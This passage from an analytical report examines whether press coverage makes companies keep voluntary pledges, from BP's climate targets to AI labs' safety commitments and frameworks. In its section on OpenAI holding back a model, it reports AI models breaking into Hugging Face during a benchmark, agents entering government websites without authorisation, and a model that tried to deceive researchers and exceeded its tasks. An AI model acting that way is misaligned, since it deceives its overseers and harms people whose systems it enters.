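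Companies' stated reasons partly support both sides. According to NewClimate Institute, French and Swedish companies admitted to greenhushing most often, citing stricter regulation, scrutiny from customers and a lack of data to support their claims. A company without the data is right to keep quiet. In South Pole's second survey, 57% of oil and gas companies blamed fear of scrutiny by investors. That fits Lyon and Maxwell's model, in which heavy pressure leads some companies to disclose nothing, though a company faces no consequences for its survey answers, and blaming critics is more flattering than admitting it has no plan.

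### Audiences that reward a walk-back

The deterrence formula assumes that every audience thinks worse of a company for a broken pledge, but some of BP's investors wanted the company to break its pledge. In the earlier fictional example, sustained coverage brought the expected loss from breaking a pledge to $89 million, including $5 million from investors. Suppose investors would instead reward the company with $80 million if they heard of the change, and there is a 50% chance that they hear. The expected loss falls to $44 million, less than the $50 million the company gains by breaking the pledge. If coverage raises that chance to 90%, the loss falls to $12 million. Publicity then helps the company, so it has good reason to announce its retreat in a press release.

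Press coverage seems most likely to hurt a company for dropping a pledge when the people who disapprove control something the company needs and nobody equally powerful approves. Coverage also has more effect if rivals are still keeping similar promises. By February 2026 BP, Shell and TotalEnergies were all cutting clean-energy investment, according to S&P Global, so a driver angry with BP could not protest very effectively by buying fuel from Shell instead. The carbon-neutral labels were an easier target for critics because they cost little to remove and few people had a strong interest in keeping them.

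In April 2026, BP's board asked shareholders to revoke resolutions from 2015 and 2019 that require the company to report on its climate strategy. The board argued that newer disclosure laws had largely replaced them (ESG Today, *bp Shareholders Defeat Resolution Aimed at Reducing Climate Disclosures*). The proposal needed 75% of the votes and got about 47% (Ferman, 2026, *bp shareholders reject key proposals amid pressure to boost upstream focus*). BP could drop its production target without shareholder approval, but it needed that approval to end these reporting duties, so reporters will continue to get the information.

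Manifest's *BP’s AGM votes* (2026) interprets the vote as a protest by shareholders who felt shut out after BP refused to put a Follow This resolution on the agenda, so it was not necessarily about the climate. Another resolution, which won 25.86% of the votes, asked BP to show that its new oil and gas projects would be profitable. BP responded in October, but the shareholder advocacy group ACCR, which co-filed the resolution, says in *BP results leave shareholders waiting for evidence of upstream spending discipline* that the evidence is still missing. It expects an answer at BP's strategy day on December 15. Even these critics based their demand on investment returns, presumably because that argument was most likely to persuade other shareholders.

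## AI companies that changed course after reporting

Unlike BP, whose critics controlled little that it needed, AI companies depend on researchers whom their rivals would like to hire. In May 2024, a news story about how OpenAI treated departing staff led the company to change its policy within a week. Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI have all changed course after awkward coverage since then, but it is much harder to tell whether the coverage caused these later changes.

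### OpenAI's exit agreements

On Friday, May 17, 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox, who had seen the document, reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2024), who quoted the main passage that day, the ban lasted for life and also covered admitting that the agreement existed. People who refused to sign, or who signed and then spoke, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which for many was probably worth millions of dollars.

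OpenAI had made no public pledge about exit contracts, so its contracts did not, strictly speaking, break a voluntary pledge. But they silenced departing employees, the people best placed to tell reporters about broken pledges.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to the story within a day. He wrote on X on Saturday that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and promised that it would not do so if people refused to sign. He said he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed", according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.

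The following Wednesday, Piper reported on leaked documents. Incorporation papers dated April 10, 2023, and signed by Altman gave the holding company for OpenAI's equity almost unlimited power to take equity back from former employees or stop them selling it. Business Insider's *Documents leaked to Vox show OpenAI pressured departing employees over equity* (2024) adds that OpenAI gave some people seven days to sign, resisted when at least two asked for more time, and told one of them that refusing "could impact your equity". Altman's signature does not prove that he had read the passage, but it made his denial harder to believe.

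That same Wednesday, Altman and two other executives answered questions about the contracts at OpenAI's weekly staff meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). On Thursday, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested units. It also removed the clause from its exit papers and released most former staff from the ban on criticism, keeping the ban only where it bound both sides, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

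OpenAI took six days from the first story to the release. But Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had told colleagues that "the team did catch this ~month ago", and he said publicly that the company had been working on a fix. If that is true, OpenAI knew about the clause before Vox wrote about it and might have removed it without any story. It is less clear that the company would have written to everyone who had already signed, since doing so was embarrassing and was not needed to change the paperwork for future leavers. A spokesperson told Gizmodo, in *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*, that OpenAI was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now". The two stories most likely turned a slow correction for future leavers into a quick one for everybody. But nothing public shows what Kwon's team had planned, so the evidence is weaker than the dated work logs that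 tied Facebook's fix to The Markup's article.

OpenAI faced other problems that month. Two leaders of its long-term safety work, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just resigned, and Leike had publicly criticised the company. The actress Scarlett Johansson had accused it of imitating her voice. These problems were unrelated to the equity clause, but they probably made executives more eager to end the dispute with staff.

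Staff were clearly the most important audience for the reporting. Bloomberg reported that employees raised concerns about the restrictions after the Vox story. In the earlier fictional example, staff learned almost nothing new from coverage. Here, the agreement barred the people who knew most about it from telling anyone, so current employees had probably heard much less than the example assumed. The threat also involved real money, since in February 2024 OpenAI had let employees sell shares in a deal that valued it at $86 billion.

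The change appears to have lasted. In April 2025, former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Fortune (2025) reported that one of them, Todor Markov, who had moved to Anthropic, declared that Altman was "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees. The old agreement would have forbidden him to say so. That July, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) noted that, of the companies it assessed, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and that it had done so only after the media reports.

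### Google's missing model card

Google's promise was easier to check than OpenAI's contracts, because anyone could see that the promised report was missing. At the White House in July 2023, the company had agreed to publish a report on every major public model more powerful than the existing state of the art. Each report was to cover safety evaluations, important limitations and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Google made similar promises under a code of conduct drawn up by the G7 governments that October, and again at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In Seoul it also promised to explain how outsiders such as governments helped assess its models' risks.

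In late March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, saying that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Google did not publish a model card, which describes how a developer built and tested a model. The AI policy newsletter Transformer called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory, and pointed out in *Google breaks its promises* that the announcement did not contain the word "safety".

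On April 2, a Google spokesperson told two Fortune reporters that the company had tested its latest AI model before release and that a report and model cards were "forthcoming". A week later, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that neither had appeared. Google had also not answered their question about whether British or American government evaluators had tested the model.

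Google published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro dated April 16, two weeks after its first reply to Fortune and one week after the article. Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the six-page document "meager". He suggested that Google either had not finished its safety testing or had decided to withhold the results until it released the model to all users. Google replied that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

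Google's defence depends on what counts as a release. It called the March version a preview, although the public could use it through two Google products. Google wrote in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that it publishes one detailed technical report per model family, and that the next would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available. A longer report appeared in late June. As with Moderna and the end of the pandemic, the company could decide for itself when its promise applied.

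Sixty British lawmakers took up this point in an open letter that PauseAI, an activist group, published in August. They asked Google to count a model as deployed from the moment the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the outside bodies that had tested each model and when. The letter came about two months after the longer report, so it can't have prompted that report. According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, Google did not agree to any of these requests in its reply, but it did say that the UK AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5. That answered the question Fortune had asked in April, but only after the lawmakers had asked too.

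It is hard to tell how much Fortune's article influenced Google. Google had told Fortune before publication that documents were coming, and companies often publish such documents late. The article may have led Google to release the model card days or weeks earlier, and it may be why Google published six pages in April instead of waiting for the full report. But Google had already mentioned model cards on April 2, so the timing doesn't show whether the article had any effect.

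### A report that never came

OpenAI, by comparison, released GPT-4.1 that same April and said it would not publish a safety report, because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". The same reporters covered the refusal in the same magazine on April 17. OpenAI still had not published a report when Fortune mentioned it again in late August.

The coverage of both companies was similar, but Google had less room to argue that the White House commitment did not apply. OpenAI could say that it did not cover GPT-4.1 because two of its own newer models, o3 and o4-mini, beat it on many benchmarks, while Google had advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as better than its competitors. Kahn and Nolan fairly objected that OpenAI was promoting GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose safety evaluation had found some risks below the level that would block a release. Without a new report, nobody outside OpenAI could tell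 whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that level.

It is plausible that reporting works when a pledge's wording allows no exceptions and fails when the pledge has an exemption, but these two cases cannot establish that. Google may always have intended to publish and OpenAI may never have, in which case the press would have made no difference to either.

Google's later conduct suggests that the episode changed its practice only in part. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes an update to Deep Think, a version of Gemini that spends longer reasoning. Google said that its evaluations of an earlier model applied to the update, and later added that it had run further tests. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which suggested that the updated Deep Think had already been running on that new model. If so, the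 public used an undocumented model for seven days, compared with about three weeks in 2025.

### xAI's late framework

At the Seoul summit, AI companies agreed to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. xAI produced a draft dated February 10. According to Model Republic, it consisted largely of placeholders, and it applied only to models that xAI had not yet begun to develop. xAI (2025) also wrote, "We plan to release an updated version of this policy within three months." That gave reporters a specific deadline to check, May 10.

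xAI missed its own deadline for a new version of the framework. It released Grok 4 in July, and on July 17 *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) contrasted the missing report with Musk's earlier warnings that AI was more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The finished framework (xAI, 2025) is dated August 20, 102 days after the company's own deadline and about six months after the Seoul deadline. xAI published its first model card at about the same time.

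xAI's framework appeared 34 days after the Fortune article, but the timing is weak evidence that the article prompted it. The article was about a missing report on one model, and other critics were also tracking AI companies. These included AI Lab Watch, which monitors what developers do about safety, and the Future of Life Institute, which had published its summer scorecard in July. Writing a risk policy can easily take a month, so the criticism over Grok 4 may have made xAI finish the work, or the work may simply have run late.

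xAI's safety framework disappointed the people who had been waiting for it. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes the framework's standard for releasing a model, a dishonesty rate of less than one in two on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure. A model that lied in 49% of the test cases would pass. The blog's author also argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the kind of misalignment that could cause a catastrophe. The author is a committed critic of the AI companies, but the 49% figure follows directly from xAI's own threshold.

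A company can end a story about a missing document by publishing one, whatever it contains. Reporters covering the delay only had to establish whether the document had been published. Judging whether its thresholds are any good takes specialist knowledge and is harder to turn into a headline.

xAI issued a successor on December 31, 2025. In it, xAI (2025) sorts the behaviour of its models into three groups, namely how easily people can misuse them, worrying tendencies such as deceiving users, and abilities that can do harm as well as good, such as hacking. California's law requiring large developers to publish such frameworks took effect the next day. The company had missed its voluntary deadline by more than three months and met the legal one with a day to spare. One example does not prove that laws work better than reporters, but it does show what this company could do on time when there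 was a penalty.

Publishing did not much improve xAI's standing either. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the company fell from fourth to seventh in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index.

### OpenAI holds back a model

The corrections described so far all concerned paperwork. In 2026, OpenAI twice held back a model, which costs a company far more. By then, the industry had already had serious security incidents. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal OpenAI benchmark. Anthropic found that its Claude models had done something similar, and Meta reported a case of its own in August, according to MacRumors (2026).

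On August 7 Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing work on its Astra model, which had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. A White House official said that OpenAI had told the government voluntarily. On August 18 OpenAI announced a pause in some model work, saying "we always said we would take action" if capabilities ran ahead, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Because the company was referring to its own earlier promises, this looks like a safety framework working as intended. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after the first Axios report. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI classed the model as its first to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. It said it had significantly strengthened the protections against harmful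 use.

In the week of September 21, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorisation. On September 28 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, reported that the model had tried to deceive researchers in internal tests and had acted beyond its assigned tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The *Journal* described the decision as a cancellation, but Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* for the Associated Press, called it a delay.

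OpenAI's own researchers found the faults, in a model the public had never used, and the *Journal* reported a decision the company had already made, so no newspaper could have caused it directly. Coverage may still have influenced the decision through what executives expected. After a summer of headlines about AI agents breaking into other people's systems, OpenAI could guess how the press would treat a new model that did the same. In the deterrence formula, the expected loss from releasing GPT-6.1 Astra had risen before anyone reported on the model.

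OpenAI had other reasons to show restraint that summer. Its agents had entered government websites, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. A model that deceives its users would also be a commercial problem, since customers want to know what an agent has done on their behalf. The announcement also gave OpenAI something favorable to present just before its developer conference, and customers still had GPT-6 Astra, released at the start of the month, and two smaller models released the week before. By November 23 it was adding a GPT-6.2 model to ChatGPT.

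In mid-September, CNN reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body to test advanced models. According to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, the talks had started earlier, after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published an essay in July. The order of the news coverage was therefore misleading, because it made the talks look like a response to the alarming events of the previous week.

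### Anthropic delays a training run

In August Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were good enough and that it did not need to slow down. By mid-September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling for a slower pace and for outside evaluators with employee-level access. On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

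Six days earlier, Axios had reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. There are good reasons to doubt that the article caused the delay, although the OpenAI exit case also involved staff complaints and a six-day interval. Anthropic told Axios at the time that it might slow down or hold back, so it was already considering the idea. A large company also probably needs more than six days to decide to move a major training run. If the employees' worries influenced Amodei, he presumably heard them at work before he read them in the news.

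His statement that no incident was responsible deserves some weight, because so many unhappy employees could have contradicted a false one. Yet Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its models earlier in the year, and it may have been reacting to the series of incidents rather than to any single one. Amodei had also spent the autumn publicly arguing for restraint, which invited reporters to ask when his own company would begin. He would have lost credibility if it never did.

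Anthropic chose the delay in November. No pledge required it, because the company had withdrawn its unilateral pause commitment in February. Judging companies only by their published commitments would not account for this decision. Reporters also have little to hold Anthropic to, apart from the January date.

### What the corrections shared

The table compares the five cases by how long the company took to act after the first relevant story, what it gave up, and the strongest evidence that reporting mattered.

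| Case | Time to action | What the company gave up | Evidence that reporting mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, exit agreements | 6 days | A threat it said it had never carried out | Staff complained after the story, and the full release came a day after the second story |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 days | Six pages of information | Timing only |
| xAI, safety framework | 34 days | A policy with loose thresholds | Timing only |
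| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | None, as the story reported the decision | An October release | None direct |
| Anthropic, training run | 6 days | At least six weeks | Timing only |

OpenAI's exit agreements are the only case here with real evidence that reporting caused the change, though Kwon's remark leaves some doubt. Press coverage may well have sped up the changes at Google and xAI. The two decisions to hold back, in which the companies gave up the most, have the weakest links to any particular article.

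In the three earlier cases, reporters could point to a document or to the lack of one. Vox had the contract, and Fortune could show that a promised report did not exist. Neither had to prove what went on inside the company, so the companies had little to dispute. The companies could also fix the problem by editing or publishing a document. None of the three had to withdraw a product or change how it trained its models, and Google continued to publish the full report only after a model was generally available.

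Who objected also seems to have mattered. OpenAI's staff could leave, and the company met their main demand within days. The British lawmakers' letter had no legal force, and they got one answer to an old question.

All of these cases involve a company that changed course, so they probably overstate the press's influence. GPT-4.1 is a case in which the company did not change course. The most useful result of this reporting may have been that OpenAI released its former staff from their agreements, because reporters need insiders to learn much about models the public cannot use. Axios's November story about unreleased models, for example, relied on what employees believed.

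## AI safety pledges that were weakened despite coverage

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises about dangerous AI, and press coverage has not restored any of those promises to its original terms. Google's case goes back furthest, to the news stories that helped produce its promise.

### Google's promise not to build weapons

In September 2017 Google signed an 18-month contract to use AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon under Project Maven. Gizmodo and The Intercept (2018) revealed the contract the following March. More than 3,000 employees signed a petition asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work and publish a policy that Google would never "build warfare technology", according to Fortune (2018).

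By June the petition had more than 4,000 signatures and about a dozen people had resigned. On May 31 The Intercept published leaked emails in which Google's business developers expected Maven to eventually bring in $250 million a year. Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, had put the deal's value at $9 million (The Washington Times, 2018). On June 1 Greene told her staff that there would be "no follow-on to Maven" (Fortune, 2018). Google hoped to head off an employee rebellion, according to *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* (Wakabayashi and Shane, 2018).

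Some Google employees were angry about Maven before Gizmodo wrote about it, so the press did not start the protest. But many of their colleagues probably learned about the contract from the stories, and the emails suggested that managers had played it down. Google needed these employees and could not easily replace them.

A week later Google published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue. The list, as quoted by Quartz, included "weapons or other technologies whose principal purpose" was to injure people, and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". These limits were much narrower than the petition had demanded. Software that sorts drone footage arguably has a principal purpose other than injury, so Google might have been able to renew Maven under its new rule. Google had not ruled out other military AI contracts, and in 2022 it won a share of a $9 billion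 Pentagon contract for cloud computing.

On February 4, 2025, Google removed its list of AI uses it had pledged to avoid, which included weapons and surveillance. In the *Washington Post* story *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, Tiku and De Vynck compared the new page with an Internet Archive copy showing that the list was still there the previous Thursday. Google announced new principles that day in a blog post, *Responsible AI*, but the post does not mention weapons or surveillance. Most of the changes that Zhu found in AI safety frameworks similarly went unannounced.

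In the blog post, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another executive, cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that companies in democracies should help support national security. The new principles promise human oversight and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Google declined to answer the *Post*'s specific questions about weapons. When Bloomberg asked for comment, a spokesperson sent the blog post (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*).

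Lilly Irani, a professor and former Google employee, told the *Post* that the old principles had also promised to respect international law, and called the change a reminder of "the emptiness of Google's promises". The privacy group EPIC called the change a broken promise in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who had worked on new technologies for the Pentagon, thought it made sense for Google to adapt. Google's restrictions had made it unusual, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced defence partnerships the previous year.

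Google's military work then grew quickly. On April 27, 2026, it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal* quotes a contract line under which the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. That line is advisory, Google cannot see what happens on a classified network, and the government may ask Google to adjust its safety filters. More than 580 employees had asked Pichai in a letter to refuse. Google signed at four o'clock on the day of the letter, according to a person quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

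Google did keep one limit when it withdrew in February 2026 from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice control for drone swarms. It cited a lack of resources, but records reviewed by Bloomberg showed that the decision followed an internal ethics review. The public learned of the withdrawal only in April, so fear of a particular news story is unlikely to explain it.

*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) explains why staff had much less influence than in 2018. Layoffs had made tech workers easier to replace. A former employee who had resigned over Maven said Google later closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made protest harder to organise. Many employees did not know about the new contract, and the letter eventually gathered about 1,000 signatures, a quarter of the 2018 total.

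The government had also penalised Anthropic for rejecting similar terms. The Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products. As with the banks that left their climate alliance, the companies threatened with official action were those that kept a pledge. OpenAI had signed a comparable deal earlier and faced resignations and a customer boycott. Sam Altman then apologised and said that OpenAI would renegotiate parts of the deal. Google's deal, which legal experts thought was weaker than OpenAI's, attracted less attention.

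The resignations continued. A Google director left over the contracts in June (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*), and a research engineer, Sofia Liguori, left in October (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner recalls Hassabis insisting that Google's principles "haven't changed". That is hard to reconcile with the 2025 deletion, unless he meant they had not changed since then. None of these departures appears to have altered the contract.

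### OpenAI's computing power for safety

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date", meaning computing power, over four years. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI broke up the team.

Days later Fortune reported that OpenAI had not kept the promise. About half a dozen people who knew the team's work told the magazine that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips and that its share had never come close to 20%. Leike had already written publicly that his team had struggled for computing power, which supported the anonymous accounts.

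Even insiders disagreed about what OpenAI had promised. The pledge could have meant using 20% of its 2023 computing power in each of the four years, 5% in each, or very little until the last year. Because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had "to date", the promised amount would also become a smaller share of the total as the company grew. If a company's computing power triples every year, 20% of the original amount is only 2.2% of the total two years later. OpenAI could therefore have technically kept its pledge while devoting a tiny share of its computing power to the problem.

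In July 2024 five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the commitment. Altman replied on X that the company was committed to allocating at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company, and presented this as its promise from a year earlier. But "safety efforts" could include teaching ChatGPT to refuse harmful requests, which OpenAI has to do anyway to sell it, whereas the original promise was for research on a problem that brings in no revenue. The new version still sounds more generous, because the 20% is no longer tied to the computing resources OpenAI had secured by 2023. OpenAI does not appear to have published figures that would let an outsider check either version.

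This is the only case here in which the company seems to have missed its target before rewording it. Fortune's story and the senators' letter led OpenAI to restate its pledge, but by then the team no longer existed.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI published its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. Under that version, it could release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower. In a second version, published on April 15, 2025, OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

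Before adjusting anything under the clause, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions leave OpenAI less freedom than the headlines suggested, but the company itself would decide whether it had met them, except for the public acknowledgement.

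OpenAI published the clause itself, and technology reporters wrote about it immediately. They had reason to be suspicious, because a few days earlier the *Financial Times* had reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* places that story among a run of broken promises that spring. The advertised change got most of the attention, but Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed that the company had also dropped its promise to test specially fine-tuned versions of its models and had left this out of its list of changes.

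The clause may soften the public's reaction if OpenAI ever uses it, as inoculation did in the hypocrisy experiments. But it also gives reporters one definite thing to watch for, the promised public acknowledgement.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework, in September 2023. It described this Responsible Scaling Policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), if one model needed stronger security than the company had in place and a new model in training proved at least as capable, the company would "pause training" until the security was ready.

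A footnote to the same version contained an escape clause. If a competitor passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, while acknowledging the overall risk and pressing the American government to act. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, the 2023 policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", and Anthropic widened it in the next version. The pledge was therefore more conditional than many readers thought, and Williams and Freund note that Anthropic did not correct them.

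Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), effective February 24, separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its existing protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. It now presents much stronger measures, such as security that can stop foreign governments from stealing a model, as industry-wide recommendations, and writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

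It still promises to delay a very capable model if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or strong evidence that every competitor that has one, or is close to having one, has contained the risk. Neither promise applies if a single careless rival is close behind, which is probably when outsiders would most want somebody to stop.

Anthropic argues that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If it paused while others went ahead, it says, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, made the same argument to TIME in an exclusive interview published the same day. He said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Futurism reprinted the passage.

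Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with two documents. The first, a Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for security and safety research, which Anthropic calls public goals and "not hard commitments". The second is a Risk Report, in which Anthropic must assess the overall danger from its models every three to six months, including some it uses only internally, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that danger. If the argument for going ahead depends heavily on rivals being just as dangerous, the report must be approved by Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in its governance.

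Critics attacked both the change and the replacements. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, saw Anthropic's promise to stop building systems it could not control as the core of the old policy. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers accused the industry of "moving the goalposts", according to Axios. Williams and Freund mainly worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking the old pledge would have caused a scandal and publishing a gloomy Risk Report will not. They also pointed out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to black out.

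Anthropic's old policy had a threshold for models able to do the work of one of its entry-level researchers. Crossing it would have required the company to argue in detail that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Two weeks before the new policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its latest model had not crossed the threshold but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". The new policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one. Anthropic kept publishing some of the same analysis voluntarily, so it may simply have concluded that the old threshold was badly drawn, but it is reasonable to question a change made just as the rule was starting to bind.

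Anthropic has since revised the policy four times, most recently in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective July 8. In April it clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, and it gave the trust power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. It has also met some of its roadmap goals. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), in October it finished a system that searches for weaknesses in its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, nearly three months early. Anthropic designed the comparison that showed success, so this is weaker evidence than an outside test.

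In October Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode accused Anthropic of avoiding the substance of criticism over a draft AI bill. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with a list of nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the list. Anthropic first had its powerful Mythos models in February, the month it dropped the pause commitment, but did not release them generally until June, when stronger safeguards against hacking were ready. At the end of November it also paused general releases of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Anthropic has therefore held models back since dropping the pledge, but at its own discretion.

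### Google DeepMind and Meta

On the day Google deleted its list of forbidden applications, it published a new version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. In the original, from May 2024, DeepMind wrote that it would pause further release or development, or take additional precautions, if a model reached a warning level before the right protections were ready. In the February 2025 version, it described its security levels as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its adoption of them might depend on whether other companies adopted them too.

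Anthropic made nearly the same argument a year later, but Google's attracted far less notice. Google's blog post mentions only "recommendations for heightened security", which sounds like a tightening, and the deleted weapons pledge made a much better story. Any coverage that described Anthropic's 2026 change as a break with industry practice missed that Google had already made a similar one.

Meta published its first framework in the same week of February 2025. The company promised to stop developing a model that reached "critical" risk and could not be made safer, and not to release a model at "high" risk. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute listed Meta among the companies that had weakened their pause commitments, but also raised it from sixth to fourth in its rankings, according to Axios. Readers who saw only the rankings could have concluded that Meta was becoming more careful.

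### How reporters treated the changes

| Change | How it came out | Was the reason tested? | Later coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, weapons list | A newspaper compared the page with an archived copy | Google declined specific questions | Heavy in 2026, once there was a Pentagon deal |
| OpenAI, 20% of computing power | Staff told a reporter | OpenAI gave no public reason for falling short | A senators' letter two months later |
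| OpenAI, clause about rivals | The company published it | Little, as the case was hypothetical | Little |
| Anthropic, pause commitment | The company published it, with an exclusive interview | Mostly by specialists | A timeline in June, a public argument in October |
| Google DeepMind and Meta, frameworks | The companies published new versions | Hardly at all | Mainly through a scorecard |

An exclusive interview with executives lets a company give its reasons early and in its own words. The next day, Semafor ran a short, neutral item based on the TIME interview. Futurism used the same quotations in a hostile article, so Kaplan's phrase about competitors shaped even the criticism. TIME did include an outside view from Chris Painter of the evaluator METR, who worried that danger might build up gradually, with no single moment to set off an alarm.

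The obvious follow-up question was which competitor was pushing ahead without safeguards. Anthropic's policy stated that the situation the company feared "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. A reporter could then have asked why the company did not wait until it arose and use its existing escape clause. Williams and Freund addressed the escape clause within three weeks, and their answer is more favourable to Anthropic than a reader might expect from the question.

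Comparing a live page with an archived copy needs no cooperation from the company and produces facts it can hardly dispute, but it does not show why the company made the change. The *Post* could prove what Google had deleted, but Google's reasons came from a blog post that avoided the subject. In March 2025 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, used the same method on Anthropic and noticed that the company had removed its White House commitments from a web page. After TechCrunch reported this, Anthropic replied within hours that it still stood by the commitments and would make them easier to find. Anthropic had little to lose by restoring the text, which probably explains why this edit was much easier to reverse than the others.

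Only staff could have provided the account of OpenAI's computing budget, because no public document records how a company divides its chips. But most of the sources were anonymous, and the promise was vague enough for OpenAI to reinterpret it.

Reporters usually returned to a pledge when something new happened, such as a contract, a resignation or a scorecard. The Intercept (2019) went back to Maven as the contract was due to end. In June, Stan's *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (2026) gave a chronology of the company's previous six months. Waiting for an event is sensible, but it means that reporters usually aren't looking before a weakened pledge matters, which is when a company could most easily restore it.

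### Publishers' deals with AI companies

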